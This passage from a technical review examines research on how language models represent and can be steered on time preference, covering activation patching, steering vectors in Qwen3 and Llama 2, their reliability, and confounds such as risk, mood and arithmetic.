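A linear probe separated pain from pleasure perfectly from layers 0 and 1 onward. This is a weak result, because the prompts contain the words themselves and the probe was scored on the examples used to fit it. A classifier given only words and word pairs also retained much of the signal. Adding the pain-pleasure direction changed the choice most in the attention output of layer 14. Tests on individual heads suggested the effect was spread over several of them. The study covered only layers 0 to 15 of 42, so it doesn't show whether later layers matter more.

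The design also makes the direction hard to interpret. The prompts attach either pain to option 3 or pleasure to option 2, so they differ in both the feeling and the option, but both kinds favor choosing 2 over 3. It is therefore unclear how moving an activation from the pain average to the pleasure average should change the choice. A study of time preference can avoid this by using pairs of prompts in which only the delay differs and the model's answer changes with it.

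Replacing the activation with an average also changes more than swapping one direction does, because it erases everything specific to the prompt. If the choice then changes, the feeling may not be the cause.

### The missing experiment

No published study of time preference appears to have swapped a single direction between a short-delay run and a long-delay run. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call their experiment on classifying goals "directional patching", but they copied whole activations there too. "Directional" refers to whether the patch restores "short" or "long".

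The swap would need pairs of prompts that the model answers differently. One prompt might offer 100 dollars now or 150 dollars in a week, and the other 100 dollars now or 150 dollars in ten years. The researcher would find the direction using some pairs, test it on others, and compare the effect of patching it with the effects of patching the full activation and random directions. Patching between two prompts with the same delay should not change the answer.

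The answer letter normally changes along with the choice, so a further check is to swap the order of the options. The researcher could find the direction on prompts where waiting is option A, then copy its value from a short-delay run of one of those prompts into a long-delay run where waiting is option B. The copied value will push the model towards A (taking the money now) if the direction carries the letter, and towards B (waiting) if it carries the delay.

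## Steering: adding the direction and measuring the change in patience

To steer a model, the researcher adds a chosen amount of a direction to its residual stream h:

h ← h + α · d

Here d is the direction, scaled to length 1, and α is the strength. In both Qwen3 studies, a positive α pushes the model toward long-term answers and a negative α toward short-term ones.

The researcher still has to choose the layer and token positions at which to add the vector. Rios-Sialer and colleagues add it at every token. Mráz and Shenk add it at the last token of the prompt and at each token the model then generates, which leaves the activations for the offers unchanged. The outcome measure also matters, because adding the vector can make long-term wording more probable without changing which offer the model picks.

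The strength means little unless compared with the length of the activation. In Qwen3-32B, the average length of the residual stream on written choices rises from 202 at layer 24 to 355 at layer 48, so the largest strength Mráz and Shenk use, α = 128, is 63 per cent of the average at layer 24 and 36 per cent at layer 48.

If the vector is perpendicular to the activation, a push of 63 per cent of the activation's length turns the activation by about 32 degrees and makes it 18 per cent longer. A Qwen3 model rescales the activation to a standard length before each attention and MLP layer, so the original activation reaches those layers at about 85 per cent of its usual strength. A large push can therefore change the answer even if its direction represents nothing in the model. Steering experiments need a control for this, usually a random vector of the same length.

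### A vector for myopic reward

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that both Qwen3 studies use. The researchers steered Meta's Llama 2 Chat models on seven behaviors, including "myopic reward", the tendency to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later.

Each question had two answers, labeled A and B. The researchers added the letter of the myopic answer to one copy of the question and the other letter to a second copy. They recorded the activation at the letter in each copy and averaged the difference between the two over many questions. They then added the resulting vector at layer 13, at every position after the user's prompt, and tested it on 50 new questions.

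The table gives the average probability of the myopic answer in the model with 13 billion parameters. The system prompt is a general instruction that comes before the question.

| System prompt | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Encourages myopic answers | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Discourages myopic answers | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

The instruction alone raised the probability by 0.32, nearly twice as much as the vector alone. The two together raised it to 0.94. Subtracting the vector almost canceled the myopic instruction's effect but changed little when there was no instruction.

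Adding the vector also made the 7-billion-parameter model's free-text answers more myopic, raising GPT-4's average myopia rating from 1.65 to 4.38. Fine-tuning the model to avoid myopic answers lowered its unsteered rating to 0.92, but adding the vector then raised it to 6.00, so fine-tuning had not made the model harder to steer. Steering hardly changed the probability of the correct answer on a test of general knowledge, which was 0.63 without the vector, 0.65 with it added and 0.61 with it subtracted.

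These results show that adding a vector can make a model choose sooner rewards more often, but not how the effect depends on the length of the wait. The change could therefore reflect either a steeper discount rate or a general bias toward the immediate option.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

Steering can backfire on some prompts even when it works on average. If a vector raises the logit difference by 2 on two thirds of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average rises by 1.

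*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and Lynch, 2024) found that this kind of variation is common. How well steering works depends mostly on the question set rather than the model. For some concepts, irrelevant biases contribute substantially to the effect on each input, and for several, the vector stops working well after reasonable changes to the prompt.

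Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions from the collection that also supplied the myopic-reward questions. For each set, they built vectors from 250 questions and tested them on 500 others. Steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3 to 50 per cent across sets. They give no separate figure for myopic reward, so the reliability of that vector remains uncertain.

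Two measurements on the training activations predicted which sets would work. One was how closely the difference between the two answers to each question pointed in the same direction as the final vector. The other was how well the vector separated the two kinds of answers:

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average projections of the two kinds of answers onto the vector, and σ₊² and σ₋² are the variances of those projections. In the earlier example with four questions about medicine and finance, every long-term answer differed from its short-term partner by (2, 4), so all the differences pointed in the same direction. But the topics spread the projections out, which lowered d′ to about 2.2. Researchers should therefore check both d′ and how closely the directions agree.

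We can run the same check for time preference before steering. If projections follow a bell curve, the difference of means' 96 per cent accuracy on explicit answers in Qwen3-32B corresponds to a d′ of about 3.5, and its 77 per cent accuracy on implicit answers to about 1.5. Given Braun and colleagues' findings, we would expect steering to be less reliable on the implicit questions. Both Qwen3 studies report averages over prompts, so many individual prompts could have moved the wrong way. Reporting the share that did would show whether this happened.

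### Steering Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507

Rios-Sialer and colleagues took one vector from layer 26, where their probe was most accurate, and added it at layers 19 to 27. They measured the effect on 20 explicit questions. For each question, they supplied the long-term and short-term answers in turn and computed each answer's average log probability per token. The score S is the long-term answer's average minus the short-term answer's, averaged over the questions.

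Without steering, S was 0.17, so the model already slightly favored the long-term answers. The table gives S for some of the layers.

| Strength | Layer 19 | Layer 21 | Layer 22 | Layer 23 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 1.30 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.14 | 0.87 |

The highest score, 1.39 at layer 22, is 1.22 above the unsteered score. S is an average per token, so this increase corresponds to a factor of e^1.22, or about 3.4, per token. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe it as 3.4 times higher odds for the long-term answer, but the odds between whole answers depend on their length. For two answers of eight tokens each, 1.22 per token adds up to 9.8, which multiplies those odds by about 17,000. Neither number measures how often the model would change its choice.

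The vector also acts on the answer's tokens while the model scores them. It could therefore raise S by making long-term wording more likely from one word to the next, without changing the model's preference between the two plans.

These scores cover only positive strengths. The evidence that steering works in both directions comes from 13 open questions, such as what a team should focus on during a major organizational challenge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each answer from −10 for short-term to +10 for long-term. At layer 22, a strength of 50 raised the average rating by 2.2, and a strength of −50 lowered it by 4.0. At layer 26, the changes were only +1.0 and −0.1.

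Long-term steering produced words such as "resilient" and "future-ready", while short-term steering produced advice to stay calm and deal with what was urgent. The researchers told Claude to look for time-related keywords when rating the text, and they did not check its ratings against human ones. The test therefore mainly shows a change in how the model writes.

In pilot runs, the text became incoherent at a strength of 60. The average short-term and long-term activations are 30.3 apart at layer 26. A strength of 50 is 1.65 times that distance, and 60 is about twice that distance, so both move an average short-term activation well past the long-term average.

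Rios-Sialer and colleagues report no random-vector control for these experiments, and neither test offers the model money after a delay. Their results are better evidence that steering changes long-term and short-term language than that it changes discounting.

### Steering written choices in Qwen3-32B

Mráz and Shenk gave Qwen3-32B both answers to each question in random order and asked it to choose. They used the same test questions as for the probes, 100 explicit and 300 implicit. They had a separate steering vector for each of the seven layers and used strengths from −128 to 128.

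Steering had the largest effect at layer 44. On the explicit questions, the model chose the long-term answer 33.7 per cent of the time at −128, 76.8 per cent without steering and 93.1 per cent at +128, a swing of 59.4 points. On the implicit questions, the swing was 36.5 points.

Negative steering shifted the choices by 43 percentage points and positive steering by only 16, but the unsteered rate could rise by at most 23 points. In log-odds, which allow for this ceiling, the shifts were 1.9 and 1.4, so the two effects were closer in size than the percentage-point shifts were.

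The choice rates exclude answers that the researchers' software could not classify as either option. When the researchers repeated the experiment with random sampling, these made up 6.6 per cent of answers without steering and 12.2 per cent at +128. In the worst case for positive steering, all the unclassified answers at +128 would be short-term and all those without steering would be long-term. The long-term share would then still rise from about 76 to 80 per cent, a much smaller increase than when these answers are excluded.

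As a control, Mráz and Shenk added a random vector of the same length, perpendicular to the short-long direction. It moved choices by at most 5.6 points on the explicit questions and 5.5 points on the implicit ones, and the direction of the change did not consistently match the vector's sign. The length of the added vector alone therefore cannot explain the much larger effect at layer 44.

### From written choices to money

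The monetary test is more informative because the direction came from written answers, not from questions about sums and delays. Mráz and Shenk repeated their 768 money questions at each strength and computed the indifference multiplier, the ratio of delayed to immediate money at which the model is indifferent. The results at layer 40 are:

| Strength | Geometric mean of the multiplier | Choices of the later sum |
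|---|---|---|
| −128 | 8.34 | 36.3% |
| 0 | 2.67 | 54.7% |
| +128 | 1.12 | 80.4% |

Averaged over the 12 delays, the model needed about eight times the money to wait with negative steering, and 12 per cent more with positive steering. Fewer than 1 per cent of answers at either extreme were unreadable, so broken text does not explain the change.

The random control worked less cleanly here than on written choices. For the short-long direction, the multiplier at −128 was 4.55 to 14.46 times the multiplier at +128, depending on the layer. For the random vectors, it was 0.39 to 1.69 times. At 0.39, reversing the sign of a random vector changed the multiplier by a factor of about 2.6, in the opposite direction to the short-long effect. Adding a vector of this size can evidently disturb monetary choices whatever its direction, but the short-long direction had a larger effect, with the expected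 sign at all seven layers.

One random vector per layer is also too small a sample to show how unusual the real effect is, whereas twenty or more would show this. Even then, a random direction is unlikely to correspond to any clear property, so having a larger effect than random directions does not show that the short-long direction affects choices because it represents time rather than, say, abstract language.

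### Did the discount rate change?

Steering could raise the multiplier by making the model discount more steeply or by biasing it against any later offer. These two effects would produce different patterns across delays.

Under hyperbolic discounting, the multiplier for a delay of t days is m(t) = 1 + kt. Negative steering could raise k from 0.001 to 0.004, or it could leave k at 0.001 but triple the multiplier for any delayed offer.

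| Delay | k = 0.001 | k = 0.004 | k = 0.001 with threefold bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.001 | 1.004 | 3.00 |
| 30 days | 1.03 | 1.12 | 3.09 |
| 1 year | 1.37 | 2.46 | 4.10 |
| 10 years | 4.65 | 15.60 | 13.95 |

Raising k multiplies the indifference ratio by about 1.09 at 30 days and 3.4 at ten years, whereas a plain bias multiplies it by 3 at every delay.

Mráz and Shenk report a pattern closer to a change in k. At layer 40, the multiplier at −128 was a median of 4.90 times the multiplier at +128 across the 12 delays, but over 56 times at ten years. The ten-year figure is a lower bound because, with negative steering, the model took the immediate money at every ratio tested for that delay, up to the maximum of 100.

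At +128, the ten-year multiplier is about 1.79 (100 divided by 56), which implies a k of about 0.0002. Using this k for all 12 delays gives a geometric mean of 1.12, matching the reported value. At −128, a k of about 0.066 would reproduce the median ratio of 4.90. With the multiplier capped at 100, this k would give a geometric mean of about 7.5, somewhat below the reported 8.34. It would also put the five-year multiplier at the cap, although Mráz and Shenk mention a capped value only for ten years. A roughly 300-fold change in k therefore fits these summary figures fairly well.

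The agreement at +128 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measured multiplier cannot fall below 1, the lowest ratio tested. Suppose the model starts with k = 0.001 and steering divides every multiplier by 3. With the floor, the multipliers for the four delays in the table would be 1, 1, 1 and 1.55. The measured multiplier would barely change at one day and would fall threefold at ten years, as it would if k had fallen. Positive steering at short delays therefore cannot distinguish the two explanations.

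Negative steering can test for a uniform bias toward immediate rewards, because the multiplier can rise a lot at short delays. A model with a threefold bias would turn down 250 dollars tomorrow for 100 dollars today. Mráz and Shenk describe the effect as delay-dependent, with most of the change at long delays. This counts against a uniform bias as the whole explanation.

A constant shift in the logits could still look like a change in k. Suppose the logit difference changes by 4 for each unit of ln(L/S) at short delays but by only 1 at long delays, where L is the later sum and S is the sooner one. Lowering the logit difference for waiting by 2 would then multiply the indifference ratio by e^(2/4), or 1.6, at short delays and by e², or 7.4, at long ones. Researchers can check for this by measuring the logit difference at every amount and delay, rather than recording only the choice.

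Even a clean change in k could mean that steering altered the model's estimate of how long a delay is, not how it values waiting. In the formula, multiplying every delay by four has the same effect as multiplying k by four. Asking the steered model to compare or estimate durations, with no reward involved, would help separate the two explanations.

### Why reading and steering work best at different layers

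In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, steering works best at layers below the probe's best layer. In Qwen3-32B, steering changed written choices most at layer 44, above the layers where the difference of means best classified explicit answers (layer 24) and implicit answers (layer 32).

The best layer to steer also depends on which outcome is measured. The table shows, for each layer, the largest swing in explicit choices and the effect on the monetary multiplier. The monetary figures come from the runs with random sampling, where the unsteered multiplier was 3.22.

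| Layer | Swing in written choices | Multiplier at −128 | Multiplier at +128 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 23.9 points | 8.48 | 1.63 | 5.2 |
| 28 | 25.3 points | 10.95 | 1.46 | 7.5 |
| 32 | 37.6 points | 15.20 | 1.10 | 13.8 |
| 36 | 37.5 points | 12.08 | 1.12 | 10.8 |
| 40 | 28.0 points | 7.84 | 1.18 | 6.6 |
| 44 | 59.4 points | 10.08 | 2.36 | 4.3 |
| 48 | 25.7 points | 15.11 | 2.09 | 7.2 |

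Steering at layer 44 has the largest effect on written choices and the smallest on money choices, while steering at layer 32 has the largest effect on money choices. If steering changed one general preference for waiting, we would expect the layers to rank more similarly on the two tasks. At layer 44, the vector may affect which kind of written answer the model chooses more than how it trades money against delay.

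The reversal between the two studies is also less certain than it seems. The probe in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 may be no better at layer 26 than at neighboring layers. The steering sweep started at layer 19, which tied for the highest score at a strength of 20, so the best steering layer may be below layer 19.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues added the layer 26 vector at every layer they tested, whereas Mráz and Shenk used each layer's own vector. A vector from one layer can work well at another. Panickssery and colleagues found that a vector from layer 13 of Llama 2 had even larger effects at some earlier layers than at layer 13, but that its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest that by that layer the model may already have used the relevant information for further processing.

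Some of the difference may come from which token positions are steered. When the vector acts on the whole prompt, attention can carry its effect from the question to the answer. The patching results suggest that much of this transfer happens around layers 21 to 24 in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, so steering after those layers would be too late to use it. Mráz and Shenk steer directly at the position where the answer forms, so their method doesn't need this transfer and could work at later layers.

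Activation length can also distort the comparison. Panickssery and colleagues warn that using the same strength at every layer can skew the choice of the best layer, because activations usually grow with depth. The same α is a relatively larger push at earlier layers. This could help explain why earlier layers did better in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, but it cannot explain the result at layer 44 in Qwen3-32B, where the relative push was smaller than at layers 24 to 40.

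A fair test would add each layer's own direction at the same token positions, scaled to the same fraction of the activation's length. Running this test on both models with both tasks would show whether a real difference remains.

### Would an instruction do the same?

Mráz and Shenk do not compare steering with telling the model to think about the long or short term, which they acknowledge is a limitation. In Llama 2, the instruction had a larger effect than the vector. If a sentence such as "give the advice that will be best in ten years" changes the multiplier as much as steering at a strength of 128 does, steering offers little practical advantage for this purpose.

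The instruction might also fail, as similar ones did for several of the models Mazyaki and colleagues tested. A vector that worked where instructions failed would be useful.

A comparison between instructions and steering vectors should use the same 768 money questions for both, try several wordings of each instruction, and report the multiplier at each delay. It should also compare side effects only when the two methods change the multiplier by the same amount. For example, if an instruction and a vector both raise the average multiplier to 5, researchers can check which of them does more damage to arithmetic, factual answers or coherent writing.

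To help explain what the vector does, researchers could also tell the model to "think long-term" without steering it, and record how far the activation moves along the short-long direction. If the instruction changes the model's choices but barely moves the activation along that direction, the model has another way of becoming more patient.

### Travel planning

Mráz and Shenk also tested whether steering affects a practical skill, travel planning. They steered at layer 40 and used 180 requests from TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a model plans complete itineraries, including transport, accommodation, meals and attractions. The requests covered three levels of difficulty and three trip lengths.

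The main measure was the share of individual commonsense checks that the plans passed. Without steering, the model delivered a plan for 96.7 per cent of requests, but almost none of the plans satisfied all the requirements, so the stricter, all-or-nothing measures were unlikely to reveal a change.

Negative steering lowered the pass rate. Moderate positive steering raised it, but the strongest positive steering lowered it again. Mráz and Shenk suggest that a strength of 128 moves the model too far from its normal activations and begins to damage the text. The monetary multiplier was still close to its lowest value at that strength, so an intervention can produce very patient choices while making the model worse at planning.

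The improvement at moderate strengths does not show that the model became more patient, because planning an itinerary rarely involves a sacrifice now for a larger benefit later. A vector that encourages systematic, strategic writing could make the plans more complete without making the model more patient. Mráz and Shenk do not know which checks changed, and their random-vector controls cover only the two choice tasks. Running a random-vector control on the itineraries would show whether the gain is specific to the direction, and comparing the 60 requests at each trip length would show whether it is larger for longer plans.

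### Following a curve

Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that the text may break down at a strength of 60 because steering in a straight line moves the activations off the curve that represents time horizons. They propose steering along the curve as future work. Braun's master's thesis on the Llama 2 experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), also attributes unreliable steering to straight directions that poorly approximate how the model represents the behavior.

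*Angular Steering* (2025) proposes controlling behavior by rotating activations instead, which changes an activation's direction but keeps its length. In the earlier example of time horizons on a semicircle with a radius of 10, a straight step of 10 from the top ended 4.1 outside the semicircle. Rotating about 57 degrees around the center would cover the same distance and end on the semicircle.

Rotating the activation works only if the rotation has the right plane and center. Rotating about the origin keeps the activation's length constant, but the curve of time horizons may be centered somewhere else or may not be circular. A researcher would have to estimate the curve's shape from prompts with many different deadlines.

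The damage to the text may also come from the size of the push rather than from curvature. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers degraded free-text answers for other behaviors too, and any large push weakens the rest of the activation. A simple first test would be to add a random vector at a strength of 60. If the text became equally incoherent, the size of the push would be enough to explain the failure. If it stayed coherent, researchers could compare straight and curved steering at strengths that change the monetary choices equally, and see which leaves the text more coherent.

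## Checking that the direction is about time and not risk, mood or arithmetic

Mráz and Shenk changed how much extra money Qwen3-32B required to wait by steering it along a short-long direction. A vector that changed the model's risk tolerance, mood or preference for large sums could have had the same effect. To show that a direction concerns time, researchers have to test whether steering along it changes choices about delay and leaves other choices largely unchanged.

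The test is fair only if the other choices are as easy to shift as the choices about delay. Suppose steering raises the share of delayed sums that a model accepts from 50 to 80 per cent, an increase of 1.39 in log-odds. If the model already accepts a gamble 99 per cent of the time, the same increase raises that only to 99.75 per cent. The vector would look selective even though it had the same effect on both tasks in log-odds. Researchers can avoid this by choosing amounts at which the unsteered model is close to indifferent. They should also confirm that some other vector changes how often the model accepts the gambles.

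### How risk can look like impatience

Risk is the hardest rival explanation to rule out, because a delayed reward may never arrive. Suppose a person doesn't mind waiting at all but believes that a promised payment has a 10 per cent chance of failing each year. To this person, 150 dollars promised in t years is worth 150 · 0.9^t on average, which is 135 dollars for a one-year wait and 98.4 dollars for a four-year wait. The person would therefore turn down 100 dollars today if the wait were one year, but take it if the wait were four years.

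An impatient person who trusts the payer completely and discounts exponentially at k = 0.105 per year would value every offer the same as the other person does, because e^(−0.105t) equals 0.9^t. Both would stop waiting for the 150 dollars once the delay exceeds about 3.8 years, and we could not tell them apart from any set of choices between delayed sums.

*What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper by Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), shows how impatience and risk can also combine. If β is the discount factor for one period and p is the chance that everything ends during that period, choices depend only on the product β(1 − p). A chooser with β = 0.95 who faces a 10 per cent risk therefore makes the same choices as one with β = 0.90 who faces a 5 per cent risk, because the product is 0.855 for both.

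A hyperbolic curve doesn't rule out risk either. Suppose the chooser doesn't know the failure rate λ and gives each possible rate a probability density of (1/k) · e^(−λ/k), which has a mean of k. Averaging the survival probability e^(−λt) over these rates gives 1/(1 + kt), the hyperbolic discount function. A chooser with no impatience could therefore make all the same choices as a hyperbolic discounter.

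Attitudes to risk are also linked to how useful extra money is. Suppose x dollars are worth x^ρ to a chooser. A chooser with ρ = 1 values a 50 per cent chance of 100 dollars the same as a sure 50. A chooser with ρ = 0.5 is risk-averse and values that chance the same as a sure 25. Suppose both value a benefit in one year at 80 per cent of the same benefit today. To give up 100 dollars now, the first needs 125 dollars in a year and the second needs 156. The standard hyperbolic formula would therefore give the second a discount rate 2.25 times as high, even though their time preference is the same.

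A gamble that pays out today can distinguish these two explanations, because lowering ρ reduces the sure amount the chooser considers equal to the gamble, while raising k doesn't change it.

### Steering risk and measuring patience

Leng and Nguyen, in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs* (2025), tested several language models on gambles, delayed payments and splitting money with another player. They trained a sparse linear probe, which uses only a few of the numbers in each activation, on prompts that elicit risk-averse and risk-seeking answers. The resulting "risk axis" ordered the models' choices between lotteries.

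They then pushed the activations along this axis. Pushing toward risk seeking lowered the discount rate implied by the models' choices, and pushing toward risk aversion raised it. The same intervention only weakly increased how selfishly the models divided money, and the increase differed between models. The published abstract gives the direction of these shifts but not their size, so the result shows that risk and delay are linked but not how strongly.

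Leng and Nguyen conclude that the risk dimension also governs time preference. They note that this link is the reverse of the human pattern, in which more risk-averse people tend to be more patient. In a talk also titled *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng (2026) describes the effect of steering on choices as causal evidence that the axis is part of the decision mechanism, but steering alone can't establish that the model normally uses the axis.

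The link has several possible explanations. If a model treats a delayed payment as a gamble, it should choose to wait more often once it is more willing to take risks. Steering could also raise ρ, which would lower the measured discount rate without affecting impatience. Or the axis might make large sums more attractive, which would favor both the gamble and the delayed payment because they usually offer the larger number. But that should also have made the models keep more money for themselves, so the weak effect on selfishness counts against this explanation, though it doesn't rule it out.

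To test whether a short-long direction changes attitudes to risk, researchers would need to add that direction and measure choices between immediate gambles. Steering risk and measuring patience would not answer the question, even if the effect were strong. Suppose one number in an activation represents danger and another represents delay, and that gambles depend only on danger while choices about waiting depend on both. Changing the danger number would then affect both kinds of choice, but changing the delay number would affect only choices about waiting. No published study appears to have run the test with immediate gambles, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave the interaction with risk to future work.

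### When a risk vector works

Finding that a risk vector doesn't change a model's patience is informative only if the vector does change the model's risky choices. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) shows that whether it changes them can depend on how researchers build the vector.

Researchers asked Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to choose between pairs of gambles that paid 0, 50 or 100 dollars with varying probabilities. The chosen gamble stayed for the next round, and a random new one replaced the other. Over 3,000 rounds, the researchers scored the model's preference for different combinations of probabilities by how often it kept them. They then used regression to predict these scores from the model's activations and used the regression weights as a steering vector.

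They built a second vector from the sure amounts the model stated for the same gambles, and a third from the average difference between the activations for words such as "danger" and "gamble" and those for words such as "safety" and "certainty". They tested all three on four choices, including one between an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 and a sure $3,000, and a matching choice between losses. The two vectors based on the model's evaluations moved its choices in the intended direction, but the vector based on words had little effect.

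This result shows that a vector built from words about risk may fail to change risky choices. If such a vector left the discount rate unchanged, that wouldn't be evidence that risk and patience are separate. The result doesn't show that regression is generally better than a difference of averages, because the methods also used different texts.

Nor would comparing a risk vector directly with a time vector settle whether they affect the same choices. The two successful risk vectors were both meant to capture the model's attitude to the same gambles, yet their correlation was −0.63 at layer 1, 0.04 at layer 10 and 0.64 at layer 41. If two risk vectors can be almost uncorrelated at layer 10, a low correlation between a risk vector and a time vector there is weak evidence that they affect different choices.

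### Risk and patience in a job search

Cook and colleagues compared a patience vector with a risk vector on a task that involves both. The model plays an unemployed worker who receives a benefit b each day and a random wage offer w. It can accept the wage permanently or wait for another offer, but it may die on any given day. The lowest wage it accepts, called the reservation wage w̄, indicates its patience:

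w̄ − b = β / (1 − β) · E[max(w − w̄, 0)]

The left side is what the worker gives up today by rejecting an offer equal to the reservation wage. The right side is the expected gain from better future offers. Suppose the benefit is 100 dollars and offers are equally likely to be 100 or 200. A worker who accepts nothing below 150 gives up 50 dollars a day for an expected improvement of 25, which implies β = 0.67. If the worker also has a 10 per cent chance of dying each day, 0.67 is β(1 − p), and the worker's own β is 0.74.

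Cook and colleagues built two vectors, one from prompts about patience and one from prompts about risk tolerance, using pairs that differed in a few words. Both vectors changed the models' choices in some cases and failed in others, and neither worked noticeably better. With Microsoft's Phi 4, the risk vector moved the estimated β over a wide range, up to about 0.85. It had no effect on Google's Gemma 3 at any strength.

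The failure with Gemma 3 seems specific to the job-search task. When Cook and colleagues asked the same model to divide a sum of money, it normally kept all of it, but a fairness vector applied at extreme strength made it share. They suggest that the job search may be too complex for a single vector to work reliably, or that some preferences are spread widely through the network.

The patience and risk vectors could have performed similarly because they changed the same property. The task could also explain the similarity, since a lower β and a higher chance of dying both reduce the reservation wage. Testing both vectors on immediate gambles and, separately, on delayed but certain payments would distinguish these possibilities.

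The stated risk also appears to have had little effect on the models' answers. A higher chance of dying should lower the reservation wage, because there is less time to benefit from a better offer. It had no statistically detectable effect in seven of the eight models, and in the eighth, OLMo 2, the reservation wage rose. The effect of the risk vector on Phi 4 is therefore hard to explain as a change in how that model weighted the stated chance of dying.

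If statements about risk don't affect the model's choices, adding "payment is certain" to the prompt will change nothing, whatever the steering vector represents. Before running any test that guarantees a delayed payment, researchers should check that the model chooses that payment less often when the prompt gives it a 20 per cent chance of failing.

### Mood and urgency

Short-term answers often sound urgent, so a short-long direction may also encode something like fear or calm. Tak and colleagues studied how emotions affect a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, either by telling the model in the prompt to act as if it felt an emotion or by adding an emotion vector to its activations.

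Describing an emotion in the prompt and steering the model with an emotion vector both changed its risky choices. When the prompt described fear, the model almost never gambled, whatever the odds. A fear vector had a milder effect, and the model's choices still depended on how much it could win. When the prompt described anger, the model gambled even when the gamble was worth less on average than the sure sum.

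Fear also lowered ρ, the exponent that describes how useful extra money is. Without steering, ρ was close to 1. As the earlier calculation shows, lowering ρ increases the extra money the model must be offered to wait, even if its time preference stays the same. A vector that made the model more fearful could therefore raise its apparent discount rate.

Tak and colleagues also included choices between sooner and later payments in their tests of emotion. In people, sadness reliably increases impatience for money, which psychologists call "myopic misery". Across all the tasks combined, emotional prompts brought Qwen3-4B closer to the human pattern than emotion vectors did, but this doesn't establish an effect on the payment choices specifically.

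Any shift in this model's delay choices would also be hard to interpret. Even without steering, the model required less compensation for longer waits. If steering toward sadness made it choose the later payment less often, the cause could be a general bias against waiting, a change in how it responds to the length of the delay, or less consistent answers. Tak and colleagues found that emotional steering modestly reduced the model's compliance with tests of rational choice, and stronger steering reduced it further.

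Researchers could test whether a short-long direction tracks mood by describing the same offer in calm and urgent language and comparing the projections onto the direction. They could also add a fear or calm vector, scaled to change the model's tone as much as the short-long vector does. If the fear vector changed the premium for waiting about as much as the short-long vector did, mood could explain much of the short-long vector's effect.

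### Another property in the same layers

Rios-Sialer and colleagues could also tell how reliable a chain of reasoning was from the layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that seem important for time. To test this, they wrote 1,250 chains of two to four arithmetic steps and inserted mistakes, such as a wrong operator or unit, into some of them.

Their probe was about 95 per cent accurate at telling whether a chain already contained an error, but only about 74 per cent accurate at telling whether the current step was the faulty one. They suggest these layers may have a more general function.

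Rios-Sialer and colleagues also compared the direction for errors with the direction for short-term and long-term answers. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Here it was between −0.05 and 0.09 at the layers they list, and it did not differ detectably from chance at any layer. They therefore expect that steering temporal preference would not disturb the model's sensitivity to errors.

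The comparison rules out strong alignment, but it is weaker evidence that the network represents the two properties separately. The researchers had first reduced the activations to 50 dimensions, where the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of only about 0.14, so many pairs of directions would pass this test.

Perpendicular directions can also carry related information. At layer 10, the probe trained on temporal answers predicted with 73 per cent accuracy whether a chain contained an error, and at several layers from 19 to 25 it scored 57 to 65 per cent. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that the two properties overlap along a curved surface in activation space.

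A simpler possible explanation is that the two probes share information because activations along their directions are correlated, which requires no curvature. For example, if activations consist of two numbers that always rise and fall together, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but a reading along either one perfectly predicts the other.

These results all concern what researchers can read from the activations. To test selectivity, they would have to add the temporal vector and check whether the model still notices inserted errors, then add the error vector and measure the model's choices about delay.

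### Arithmetic without a preference

A model could also answer questions about delayed money by calculating interest. Suppose it assumes a savings rate of 5 per cent a year and waits only if the later sum is larger than the sooner sum would grow to at that rate. To give up 100 dollars today, it would need more than 105 dollars in one year or about 163 dollars in ten. These choices match exponential discounting with a k of about 0.049 per year, although the model has only compared two numbers. Steering that changed the assumed interest rate would then seem to have changed the model's patience.

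Changing the interest rate stated in the prompt would show whether the model uses the rate to calculate its choice. A model that does so could still have a time preference, because interest rates should affect an impatient person's choices too. Rewards that can't earn interest, such as days without pain, provide a better test.

Predicting choices from a model's activations is not enough to show that the model has a time preference. *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024), an earlier paper by Zhu and colleagues, studies a much smaller language model trained on arithmetic. The model's internal representations predict how people choose between sooner and later rewards, even though learning arithmetic doesn't require a preference for having money sooner.

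The likely reason is that arithmetic requires a network to represent and combine quantities, and choices about delayed money depend on those same quantities. A regression can then learn how people weigh them. Similarly, a direction that predicts Qwen3's choices very accurately might represent the result of a calculation that isn't specific to waiting.

One control would give the model the same numbers without a choice, for example by asking it to calculate 150 / (1 + 0.01 × 365). If the projection changes just as it does when the prompt offers 150 dollars in a year, the direction probably represents the calculation. Researchers could also ask the steered model to calculate the return from waiting. An error would suggest that steering had damaged its arithmetic.

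Arithmetic can also make a vector look more specific to time than it is. Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B with reasoning chose between gambles almost entirely by their average payoff. If a model calculates the answer to a gamble, steering may affect that choice less than it affects choices about delayed payments, which have no single correct answer. Using gambles whose average payoff equals the sure amount would reduce this problem.

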